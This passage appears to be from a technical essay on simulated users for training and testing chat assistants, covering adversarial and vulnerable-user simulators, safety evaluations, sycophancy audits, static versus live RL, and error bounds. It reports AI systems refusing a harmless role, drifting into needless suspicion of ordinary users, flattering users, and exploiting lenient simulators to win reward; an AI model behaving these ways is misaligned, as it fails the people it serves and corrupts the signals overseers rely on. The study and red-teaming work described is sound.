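*UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, also scripts disagreement. Its simulated users report a software fault clearly or vaguely, and they may have a correct theory of the cause, a mistaken one or none. In two settings, the user starts with the same mistaken diagnosis but reacts differently when the agent disagrees. The designers wrote these behaviours themselves but used records of real coding sessions to set how often each occurs. A shop could likewise use its own chat logs to decide how many simulated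 customers should object to a refusal.

Phan and colleagues train a simulator to act out their 13 behaviours in customer-support scenarios. Each training conversation has one assigned behaviour or, in a third of cases, none. A grading model gives scores between 0 and 1 for showing the behaviour ($e$), showing it at a suitable point ($p$), sounding natural ($n$) and staying consistent with the task ($c$). The reward is

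$$
r = \frac{2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c}{5}
$$

The reward is halved if the simulator describes its behaviour instead of acting it out. At the start of training, the larger of the two models did this in 41% of conversations, for example by writing that it would now behave "as a frustrated customer". This largely stopped within 50 training steps. With no behaviour assigned, the trained simulators still scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation, so they had not become uncooperative by default.

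Consistency with the task makes up only a tenth of the averaged reward, so a simulator that plays its part perfectly can make the serious mistake of contradicting the scenario and still earn 0.9. In practice, consistency barely changed during training.

### Searching for realistic behaviour

A hand-written script contains only the difficulties its author thought of. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduces *Persona Policies*, a method that searches for behaviour instead. A coding agent writes programs that generate personas, and an evolutionary search favours programs whose simulated users seem human and cover the range of behaviour found in real conversations. The selected program can then write personas for any task in the same domain without changing what the simulated user wants.

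Chopra and colleagues also fine-tuned agents with these personas and tested the agents with live participants. Task success was 23% higher than for the default baselines. A test with people is much stronger evidence than a test with another simulator, but the result applies to the whole mixture of personas, so it doesn't show how much the difficult ones contributed.

### Training the user against the assistant

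Any fixed set of simulated users becomes easier as the assistant improves. Once all the candidate replies score about equally well, the scores provide little training signal. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the simulated user too. The assistant is a health coach that uses motivational interviewing, which draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit.

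The coach and the client are separately trained versions of one 32-billion-parameter model. From a chosen point in a conversation, the coach writes three alternative messages and the client writes three replies to each. They then repeat this once, which gives 81 endings. GPT-5.4-mini scores each of the coach's messages from 1 to 5 on how well it encourages talk of change, responds to reluctance, and shows empathy. A message also gets credit for the quality of the coaching that follows it.

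DPO then trains the coach to prefer a message that scores at least as well as another on all three qualities and better on at least one. The client is trained the opposite way, to prefer messages that the coach handles worse. If the coaching after one client message scores 3, 3 and 4, and the coaching after another scores 2, 3 and 4, training makes the second message more likely. As the coach learns to deal with one kind of resistance, that resistance stops being rewarded and the client moves on to another.

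Long and colleagues ran 13 rounds and tested the coaches against the round 8 client, which had proved the hardest. The co-trained coach scored 4.25 out of 5, a coach trained with a frozen client scored 3.10, and the starting model scored 2.57. Only the co-trained coach had practised against versions of the test client, so part of its lead may come from familiarity.

The results with unfamiliar clients suggest that much of it does. Long and colleagues also compared their coach with GPT-5.5, whose prompt included the full grading rubric. The co-trained coach led by 0.92 points with the round-8 client but by only 0.07 and 0.09 with two unfamiliar clients, and GPT-5.5 did better with a third. The stronger evidence for co-training is that arguing, unwanted advice and other habits the method discourages made up only 0.33% of the coach's sentences across the four clients, compared with 12.5% of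 GPT-5.5's. The same automated judge chose the training pairs and scored the tests, although a trained practitioner's blind rankings agreed strongly with it.

The client is rewarded for making the coach do badly, and little keeps it realistic besides DPO's pull towards the client's starting model. When the round-8 client faced the coach's starting model, difficult emotions dominated 82.5% of the client's turns. Such a client is useful for finding a coach's weaknesses, but a coach's score against it is weak evidence of how the coach would do with ordinary clients.

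### Simulated users in safety tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests with adversarial simulated users on mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and self-harm. OpenAI calls them dynamic benchmarks because the conversation develops in response to the model's replies, instead of following a fixed dialogue as an older test would have. OpenAI grades every reply, and the score is the share that comply with its safety policies.

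| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and reports that the fall in emotional reliance was not statistically significant. The scores give the share of replies that comply, so they don't show how many conversations contain a violation. If 91.3% of replies comply and each conversation has ten replies, the share of conversations with at least one violation could be as low as about 9% if violations are concentrated in a few conversations, or about 60% if they occur independently. For a user at risk of self-harm, the share of conversations with a violation is probably more useful than the share of replies.

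These simulated conversations are evaluations, which OpenAI credits with enabling safety improvements. OpenAI also says it trained the model to respond safely in acute situations, but it does not describe the simulated conversations as training data.

The same document describes a test in which an attacker seeks forbidden help, adapting and escalating over several turns. A reply scores badly if it would meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI reports the worst-case success rate of the model's defences, which is more informative here than an average because an attacker can try many approaches and needs only one to work.

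#### Simulating vulnerable users

Users in mental-health tests don't clearly belong to any of the three kinds. Someone who wants a chatbot to confirm a paranoid belief is pushing it to endorse a false statement, and someone who wants approval for a reckless decision may be asking for help it should not give, but either may be acting in good faith.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six intentions, such as seeking reassurance or playing down symptoms, to create 30 simulated users. Each user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to steer each chatbot toward a clinically relevant failure without revealing that aim, and never to ask for explicit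 methods of self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when Claude judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges.

A grading model scored the replies on 13 mental-health risks. Concerning behaviour was most severe with users with psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Replacing the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one reduced the risk over the next five exchanges. As a control, Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated healthy adults with the same six intentions. Conversations with these users scored significantly lower, so the adversarial steering alone doesn't explain the results.

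The validation used 488 ratings from 27 clinicians. They rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. Their ratings of the chatbots' replies correlated with the automated ratings at 0.49 and with each other at 0.41. The automated grader therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician would have, although the clinicians agreed with each other only moderately.

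The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* shows how limited the realism ratings were. For each rating, the clinician saw only one exchange from the conversation and knew that a language model had written the user's message. Sixteen of the 27 clinicians did not disclose a specialty, and most of the others were family or general doctors. The ratings support the realism of single messages but not of how conversations unfolded. A psychiatrist on the research team did grade 270 complete conversations for safety, and those grades were close to the automated ones.

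Another validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, examined whether simulated users followed their instructions. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk usually matched the level in the prompt. Their ratings of how open the user was about that risk matched the prompt exactly in only a minority of cases, although most mismatches were by one category. Risk is hardest to detect in users who disclose little, so a simulated user that reveals more than instructed makes the test easier than its designer intended.

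### Simulators that overact

The opposite failure is a simulator that overdoes an instruction to be difficult. Phan and colleagues cite another 2026 project, RealUserSim, which found that hand-written directives led to exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying model, an effect it calls *directive amplification*.

In an example from Phan and colleagues, a τ-bench customer wants to exchange a desk lamp, and the instruction describes him as a private person who is reluctant to share information "unless it's absolutely necessary". A human playing this customer asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then provided them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details as soon as the agent asked, so the trait had almost no effect. The smaller MIMESIS simulator hesitated and then cooperated. The larger one refused to identify itself throughout and eventually asked for a transfer.

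The refusal makes the test unreliable, because an agent that rightly declines to change an order for an unidentified customer cannot complete the task, while a careless agent might change it and get a better score. The same could happen in the shop if a simulator turned "give the purchase date only if the assistant asks" into "never give the purchase date". The developer could check whether the simulator gave the date when asked directly, and discard conversations in which it didn't. Training on realistic behaviour is clearly not enough by itself, since the overacting simulator had that training.

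### Simulators that refuse the role

Sometimes the model assigned to play the user refuses. In one of Phan and colleagues' test environments, an assistant earns a reward if it shifts the user's stated position on a topic. When Claude Opus 5 was given the user's role, it returned a refusal with no text on all 672 turns they analysed. The environment substituted a stock sentence about not understanding the argument and left the user's position unchanged, so every assistant received a reward of 0.00, however well it had argued.

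The topic in the published example, access to expensive anti-ageing therapies, was harmless, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the same prompt. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted all 30 vulnerable roles without changes to the prompts. It seems hard to predict from the subject matter which roles a model will refuse, so developers need to test each combination of model and prompt.

Constant refusals are easy to spot, and with GRPO they do little harm to the policy because every advantage in the group is zero. Occasional refusals are worse. Suppose the shop's assistant handles four conversations equally well and deserves a score of 3 in each, but the simulator refuses in one and the system records a zero. The advantages are then +0.58 for the three completed conversations and −1.73 for the refused one, so training pushes the assistant away from good replies because of a fault in the simulator.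 Recording the refusal as missing data and running the conversation again avoids this.

### Does training on hostile users teach suspicion?

A policy trained mostly with hostile users might treat ordinary users as hostile. Suppose that 80% of hostile customers and 20% of ordinary ones say they need the money urgently. If half the customers in training are hostile, a customer who mentions urgency has an 80% chance of being hostile. If only one real customer in 100 is hostile, the chance is about 4%. Replies suited to the training customers would be needlessly guarded with real ones.

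The risk of teaching the assistant suspicion depends on the kind of user and on the grading. Uncooperative users with solvable tasks should not teach suspicion, because the assistant earns its score by continuing to help them. The risk is greater with users who ask for forbidden help. If the rubric penalises only harmful replies, the assistant can refuse everyone without losing points, and training does not reward it for distinguishing dangerous requests from ones that merely resemble them.

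If simulated users who insist on a claim are always wrong in training, the assistant may learn to ignore people who insist on something true. In UserSWE, the user with the correct diagnosis offers it as a tentative guess and drops it when given a better explanation, so no setting tests whether an agent will accept a correction from someone who is both right and insistent.

The live study by Chopra and colleagues is the most relevant evidence here. Agents trained with varied and sometimes difficult personas became more successful with people, which would be surprising if they had become broadly suspicious. But the personas were chosen to resemble real users, not to be hostile, and an agent can complete more tasks while also asking for unnecessary proof. The co-trained health coach is weaker evidence because none of its four test clients was plainly cooperative. OpenAI found no increase in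 undesirable responses on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm when it tested GPT-5.5 Instant online, but that check could miss excessive caution.

A direct test would be to train two copies of an assistant on data that differs only in its share of hostile users, then compare how often each copy refuses or questions ordinary users. The shop could also add a safeguard to its training data by matching every customer who presses for a refund after 41 days with one who bought the kettle 12 days ago and argues just as hard. The second customer is entitled to a refund, and the assistant can tell the two apart only by establishing the date of purchase.

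## Recorded and live conversation histories

A training conversation can begin with the user's first message or partway through. In the second case the developer supplies the earlier messages as a prefix, which ends with a message from the user so that the policy writes next. A prefix that stops at the $k$-th user message is

$$
(h_k, u_k) = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{k-1}, a_{k-1}, u_k)
$$

The policy may not have written the replies $a_1$ to $a_{k-1}$, but they appear in its context as its own earlier turns. Developers should mask these replies from the training loss, as they do the user's messages, because fine-tuning on them could teach the policy to repeat a recorded mistake.

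The developer also decides whether the conversation continues after the policy's reply. In *static-context training*, the conversation ends once the grader scores the reply, so the policy never receives a response to it. In *interactive training*, a simulator responds and the policy replies again, so the conversation develops from what the policy wrote.

### Where prefixes come from

| Source | What the policy encounters | What is missing |
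|---|---|---|
| Real logs | People's own wording and problems, in realistic proportions | People's reactions to the new policy |
| Written scenarios | Rare or exact situations with a known right answer | Realistic proportions |
| Older models' conversations | Mistakes that it has to recover from | Mistakes peculiar to the new policy |
| The policy's own rollouts | The situations its own replies lead to | Real people, if a simulator played the user |

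OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote a new final reply for real conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking. The conversations were typical of recent traffic, and identifying details were removed. OpenAI used automatic labels to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy. It later repeated the test for GPT-5.5, using conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

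Real logs suit this purpose because they preserve how often each kind of request occurs, but only the last reply in each dialogue is newly generated. If the shop's assistant learns to ask for the purchase date straight away, its real conversations will include customers' answers, which are missing from the logs of an assistant that never asked.

Developers can write scenarios for situations that may be hard to find in logs. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six recurring kinds of failure in a large Chinese chatbot's conversations and built 209 new dialogues around them, each 12 to 76 turns long. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A good reply leaves out lilies, which are poisonous to cats. Ye and colleagues set the correct answers and the scoring before adding irrelevant turns,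 then checked that the additions did not change the answers.

The strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. The 209 tasks were chosen from 1,340 candidates partly for difficulty, so this figure does not measure how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use.

Only the policy's own rollouts show how conversations develop from its current behavior. These rollouts go out of date because training changes how the policy writes, and after enough steps the earlier ones are in effect an older model's conversations.

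### Taking over a conversation that has gone wrong

Developers can use an older model's mistakes to test whether a new model would correct them or carry on in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports such tests, which typically use very long conversations where past models have already behaved badly. The scores below are the share of outputs that OpenAI's policies allow.

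| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 46.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 68.4% | 78.5% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly below its predecessor on the tests, but early measurements with live users showed an improvement, with high statistical confidence. Both results can be right, because a model may let conversations go wrong less often and still be slightly worse at recovering once they have.

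Prefixes chosen this way also favour new models to some extent. They test for the known weaknesses of older models and for few that only the new model has, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the new model has fewer faults overall.

OpenAI has since added the live tests with adversarial simulated users described earlier. According to its GPT-5.4 Thinking card, it did so because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange, and because models had begun to do so well on older tests that the scores no longer separated them. The live tests count every reply in a conversation, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table above.

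The live tests have not replaced the recorded ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports results on difficult conversations drawn from real use. It also includes tests about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent can typically be recognized only from the conversation as a whole.

Anthropic tests its Claude models with a technique it calls *prefilling*, in which a newer model continues real conversations from the middle. Users shared these conversations through a feedback button, and many were with older Claude models. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing course is harder than answering well from the start. The table compares this test with two others on suicide and self-harm.

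| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn scenarios | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taken-over real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models scored almost the same on the single messages but differed by up to 55 percentage points on the taken-over conversations. Opus 4.5 did better on the taken-over conversations than on the multi-turn scenarios, so a bad history doesn't always make a test harder. However, the two sets cover different situations, and their difficulty may differ for other reasons.

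The results for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) are less clear. In Anthropic's live audits, one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges and another grades the result. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when they continued older conversations, they corrected course only 10% (Opus), 16.5% (Sonnet) and 37% (Haiku) of the time.

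Anthropic did not select those conversations for bad replies, so some may have contained nothing to correct, and the 10% figure does not imply a 90% failure rate. A higher score is also not clearly better, since Anthropic attributes Haiku's result to training that emphasised pushback, which users can find excessive. Still, the gap between the live audits and the taken-over conversations suggests that avoiding sycophancy from the start is a different skill from abandoning it partway through a conversation.

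### Training on scenarios based on real pushback

Developers can use prefixes for training as well as testing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. People pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Sycophancy was twice as common in conversations with pushback (18%) as in those without it (9%).

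Anthropic identified the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote synthetic relationship scenarios around them. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. As described, this is closer to static-context than to interactive training, because the graded responses answer a prepared situation and no simulated user replies to them.

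Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and the rate fell in other areas too. Anthropic measured this by having the models take over real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. The test is fairly demanding because these conversations didn't come from the synthetic scenarios. However, many things change between versions of Claude, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new data contributed without a comparison model. The result is consistent with static training working well here but doesn't establish that it did.

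### How much the assistant's own words matter

Who wrote an assistant's earlier replies matters little if those replies barely affect what comes next. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier replies using 627 tasks and five models. A simulated user first revealed each task piece by piece. The researchers then replayed the same user messages, replaced every assistant reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

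Across 2,973 conversations, removing the model's own words raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shorter length alone does not explain this gain. In a controlled subset, the score rose by 0.069 when a single word replaced the model's reply and by 0.068 when that word was repeated to match the original reply's length.

The average effect is small, but some individual effects are large. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, and some would have improved on a rerun anyway. In a subset from one model, editing the history still helped more than rerunning the conversation.

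Replayed user messages may not fit the new assistant's answers, a problem that researchers on conversational question answering had already noticed. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) points out that the people who wrote the recorded questions had seen the recorded answers, not those of the model under test. Suppose a recorded assistant wrongly told the shop's customer that the limit was 60 days, and her next message is "But you just said 60!" If the new assistant has correctly said 30, that message makes no sense. Li and colleagues therefore exclude any effect an assistant's words have on what the user writes next, since measuring it requires a user who can respond.

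### The case for live training

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (not the Wang of the Turing reward), argue that recorded histories are not enough. Their argument has six steps:

1. In static-context training, the histories come from recordings in which another policy wrote the assistant's side.
2. In use, the policy's own replies enter the history, and the user responds to them.
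3. A policy that replies differently will therefore encounter different histories, and the differences can accumulate from turn to turn.
4. Static-context training gives the policy no practice with those histories, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes.
5. Interactive training gives it that practice, but a simulator that responds differently from people creates a new mismatch, which can also accumulate.
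6. Developers should therefore train the policy on live conversations, with a simulator that they have first trained to respond as people do.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and Li and colleagues' results support part of the third. The fourth is weaker, because recorded histories need not be perfect. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a maths tutor that has seen only perfect histories in training, makes a small error, faces a confused student and then makes things worse. But a developer can teach recovery without a simulator by deliberately training on prefixes full of an older model's errors, like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. Such prefixes still can't provide practice with mistakes that only the new policy makes.

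#### The bound for a change of policy

Wang and colleagues support the argument with two mathematical bounds. The first applies to a conversation with $H$ assistant turns, numbered from 0 to $H-1$. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward when policy $\pi$ holds the conversation, and $\pi'$ is a reference policy, such as the one that wrote the recordings. Each turn's reward is between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$.

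The term $\varepsilon_i$ measures how differently the two policies reply at turn $i$, averaged over the histories that the reference policy produces. It uses the $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities for each possible reply. The distance is 0 if the policies are identical and 2 if they never give the same reply. For example, if one policy refuses a refund 90% of the time and grants it 10% of the time, and the other refuses it 85% of the time and grants it 15% of the time, the distance is $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$.

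Let $\Delta_t$ be the same kind of distance between the histories that the two policies have reached by turn $t$. Both start from the same point, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. Each turn can add no more than the difference between the policies at that turn:

$$
\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t
$$

The expected reward at turn $t$ can differ because the histories differ or because the policies reply differently to the same history. The difference is therefore at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 at every turn and an $R_{\max}$ of 1, five turns give:

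| Turn | Largest difference in histories | Largest difference in that turn's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 1.5. In general,

$$
|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le R_{\max}\bigl[H\varepsilon_0 + (H-1)\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{H-1}\bigr]
$$

A difference at one turn can affect that turn and every later one, so the first difference counts $H$ times and the last counts once. Doubling the length to ten turns nearly quadruples the bound, to 5.5. This is what Wang and colleagues mean by errors compounding quadratically.

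#### The bound for an imperfect simulator

The other bound keeps the policy fixed and changes the user. $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward with real users, and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ is its expected total reward with the simulator. The simulator's error, $\delta_i$, is the $L_1$ distance between the probabilities of what a real user would do next and what the simulator would do next, averaged over the policy's conversations with real users. The same reasoning leads to

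$$
|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)| \le R_{\max}\bigl[H\delta_0 + (H-1)\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{H-1}\bigr]
$$

With a simulator error of 0.1 per turn, the bound is again 1.5 for five turns and 5.5 for ten. Switching from recordings to a simulator therefore replaces one possible source of error with another, and a developer cannot determine from the mathematics alone which is larger.

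#### What the bounds leave open

Both formulas give upper limits, so a bound of 5.5 is compatible with no difference, for example if customers steer the conversation back on course after a poor reply. The policy bound also doesn't indicate which policy is better. Training is supposed to make the policy differ from the one in the recordings, and the difference in reward may be an improvement.

The $L_1$ distance also treats a change of wording as a change of reply. "That purchase is too old to refund" and "Sorry, we can't refund this one" count as completely different, although they have the same effect on the customer's request. Two assistants that always phrase things differently would have an $\varepsilon$ of 2 at every turn. Over ten turns the bound would be 110, even though rewards between −1 and 1 limit the total difference to 20. The figure of 0.1 is reasonable for a choice between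 refunding and refusing, but probably far too low for complete messages.

The quadratic growth depends on rewarding every turn. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, only the final result earns a reward. The same steps then leave only the last row of the table, and the bound becomes

$$
R_{\max}\bigl[\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{H-1}\bigr]
$$

This grows in proportion to the length, from 0.5 for five turns to 1.0 for ten. The same change applies to the simulator bound. If rewards run from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, all these figures halve, because only the spread of possible rewards matters.

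The same applies to a team that grades the whole conversation once, at the end. Early mistakes can still ruin the result, but the case for live training depends on how often they do, which has to be measured.

### A comparison of static and live training

Wang and colleagues compared the training methods on two tasks. In MATH-Chat, a simulated student discusses a hard mathematics problem with the assistant, and the score is the percentage of the assistant's final answers that are correct. In MediumDocEdit-Chat, a simulated user gives vague instructions for a document. The score is BLEU, which measures how closely the word sequences in the assistant's final text match those in a reference text, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

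Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train three versions of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model with 4 billion parameters. One version trained on fixed histories. The other two trained on live conversations of up to seven rounds, with 32 rollouts for each task. For one of these, an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model with a prompt played the user. For the other, the user was the same Qwen model after fine-tuning on examples of user behaviour, a step they call *calibration*. For comparison, they also trained Gemma with their reproduction of an earlier method, CollabLLM, using DPO on recorded conversations.

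Each test used 200 problems and three runs. The table gives the average and the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | MATH-Chat accuracy | Document-editing BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| CollabLLM, recorded conversations | 82.3 ± 1.9 | 33.1 ± 0.4 |
| Static context | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Live, prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Live, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

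In mathematics, live training with the calibrated simulator clearly beat static training. Its further gain of 2.2 points over the prompted simulator is within the variation between runs. In document editing, its lead over static training was only 0.8 points, also too small to mean much.

The assistant trained live with the prompted simulator scored 26.1 on document editing, below both the static assistant and the model with no extra training. It also wrote the most, averaging about 4,000 tokens compared with 2,270 for the assistant trained with the calibrated simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to prompted simulators that accept bad answers or give away the right one, faults that a policy can learn to exploit.

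#### The "human" data came from a model

Wang and colleagues calibrated their simulator on data generated by another model, although they describe calibration as aligning the simulator with human behaviour. They prompted Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, to play the user in conversations with the untrained policy, and collected 1,860 conversations for mathematics and 16,028 for document editing.

Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. Wang and colleagues call this evaluation independent of the training simulator, but the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate Qwen3-235B, so the comparison favours that simulator. If Qwen3-235B stands in for the real user, the results fit the simulator bound well, because the assistant did better after practising with a closer imitation of that user. The results are not evidence that the assistant would do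 better with people.

The choice of user model alone affects scores considerably. In a reference run by Wang and colleagues, the untrained policy talked to a "proxy human" with direct access to the target answers. The policy scored 89.7% in mathematics and 36.2 in document editing, compared with 82.3% and 32.2 in the standard test.

#### Recovery or fewer mistakes?

According to the theory, live training helps because the policy learns to recover from its own errors. Wang and colleagues examined 29 mathematics problems that the untrained policy got wrong and the trained one got right. In one, the untrained policy misread a nested square root and repeated the error throughout a 14-turn conversation, despite the user's corrections. The trained policy read the expression correctly in its first reply.

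This was typical of the 29 cases. Wang and colleagues attributed 62% of them to solving the problem more directly, 24% to reading its structure correctly the first time, and 14% to a better algebraic strategy. None of these categories is recovery from a mistake. The trained policy seems mainly to have become better at mathematics, which may be why it gained much more there than in document editing. The experiment used only one maximum conversation length, so it does not test whether live training's advantage grows with the number of turns.

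### Recorded openings with a few live turns

Live training takes a lot of compute because two models have to write every conversation. Wang and colleagues used 32 processors for about four to eight hours per task. To reduce the compute needed, they suggest, but did not test, training mostly on recorded conversations and adding live training only for "a few critical turns".

In the refund case, the shop could take a recorded conversation up to the customer's first objection and have the policy and a simulator continue it for three turns. It could also run several continuations from the same point and compare them. In a short continuation, the simulator's errors have fewer turns to accumulate. With an error of 0.1 per turn and a reward at every turn, the simulator bound is 0.6 for three turns and 5.5 for ten.

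One drawback of this compromise is that the policy doesn't write its own opening. If the recorded assistant has already asked for the purchase date, the shop cannot test criterion (a). If the recorded assistant has misstated the rule, the new policy has to deal with an error it might never have made. The simulator also takes over from a real customer partway through, so the developer has to infer her hidden intent from her earlier messages.

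The shop would also miss whatever happens after the last simulated turn. Tang and colleagues found that an assistant that holds firm for five exchanges may still give in much later. Starting from a late point in a recorded conversation would bring the policy closer to that stage, but the policy wouldn't have written the earlier replies. It may behave differently after holding firm in its own words for 20 turns than after being given a history in which someone else held firm or wavered.

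Finally, the developer has to decide which turns are critical. The customer's first objection is an obvious choice for criterion (c), but Li and colleagues found that most single replies had no effect on the final result, and those that did were scattered among the rest. A developer could look for critical turns as they did, by replacing one reply at a time, but this uses some of the computation that the shorter conversations save. Openings taken from the policy's own recent rollouts would better represent its habits, but a simulator would then have written the customer's side from the beginning.

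## Branching from a shared conversation prefix

A developer can continue the same opening more than once, whether it comes from a log or from the policy's own rollouts. The score of a single continuation may depend more on luck than on the assistant's next reply. If she keeps that reply fixed and averages the scores of several continuations, she can estimate how well conversations tend to go after it.

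Let $x = (h_k, u_k)$ be the prefix, $a$ a reply to it, and $R$ the rubric score of the conversation that follows. Branching estimates

$$
Q(x, a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R \mid x, a\bigr]
$$

The average is over possible continuations of the conversation after the reply, in which the simulator draws the user's messages from $q$ and the policy draws its later replies from $\pi_\theta$. In reinforcement learning, this average is called the *value* of the reply. The *look-ahead* is the number of further turns simulated before the reply is graded. With a look-ahead of zero, the grader receives nothing after the reply.

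With $n$ continuations, the estimate is their mean score. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores.

### Changing the reply or changing the user

Most branching changes the reply. The policy writes two or more replies to the same prefix, and the scores show which one tends to turn out better. A developer can also keep the reply and change what the user writes next, either by drawing several messages from one simulated user or by trying different personas. This tests whether the reply works with different users and can show where it fails, but it doesn't produce preference pairs directly because every branch contains the same reply.

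Users' responses also affect how precisely a developer can compare replies. If $u$ is the user's next message, the variance of a reply's score has two parts:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x, a) = \operatorname{Var}_u\bigl(\mathbb{E}[R \mid x, a, u]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid x, a, u)\bigr]
$$

The first term comes from differences between users' responses, and the second from variation after the user responds. Suppose half of the shop's simulated customers accept a refusal, and their conversations score 1.00 on average, while the other half object, and theirs average 0.50. Suppose also that scores vary after that point with a standard deviation of 0.10. Twelve continuations, each with a separately drawn customer message, give a standard error of 0.08. Three customer messages with four continuations each give a standard error of 0.15. The second design takes slightly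 less computation, but its standard error is nearly twice as large.

The average also depends on the mix of users. If 90% of customers accept the refusal, the same reply averages 0.95 instead of 0.75, which nearly hides its weakness under pressure. A shop that cares about criterion (c) should look separately at the customers who object. Some trees branch on both sides of the conversation, as in the co-trained health coach of Long and colleagues.

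### When siblings are comparable

Branches from the same prefix are called *siblings*. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a causal reason for comparing them. In a set of finished conversations, assistants that ask for the purchase date might score well only because they had easier customers. With branching, the developer chooses the reply and keeps everything before it fixed, so a difference in average scores is an effect of the reply.

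Wu and colleagues describe this as front-door adjustment, a technique for estimating causal effects from observational data when a hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Branching seems simpler because it resembles a controlled experiment, which needs no correction for hidden factors if it is sound.

To compare sibling branches fairly, the developer has to give them all the same hidden intent and persona. If the customer bought the kettle 41 days ago in one reply's branches and 12 days ago in the other's, the difference in scores partly reflects the change in purchase date. If the developer inferred the intent from a log, she should use the same inference in every branch. She also has to copy into each branch anything the simulator stores outside the visible messages, such as the levels of trust and patience in Zhang and colleagues' simulator.

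Outside software must also be in the same state at the start of each branch. *TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026), a method for agents that act in simulated environments, saves the state of the environment along with the history, because the same text can lead to different results in a different state. In the shop, a refund issued in one branch must not still be in the order database when the next branch starts.

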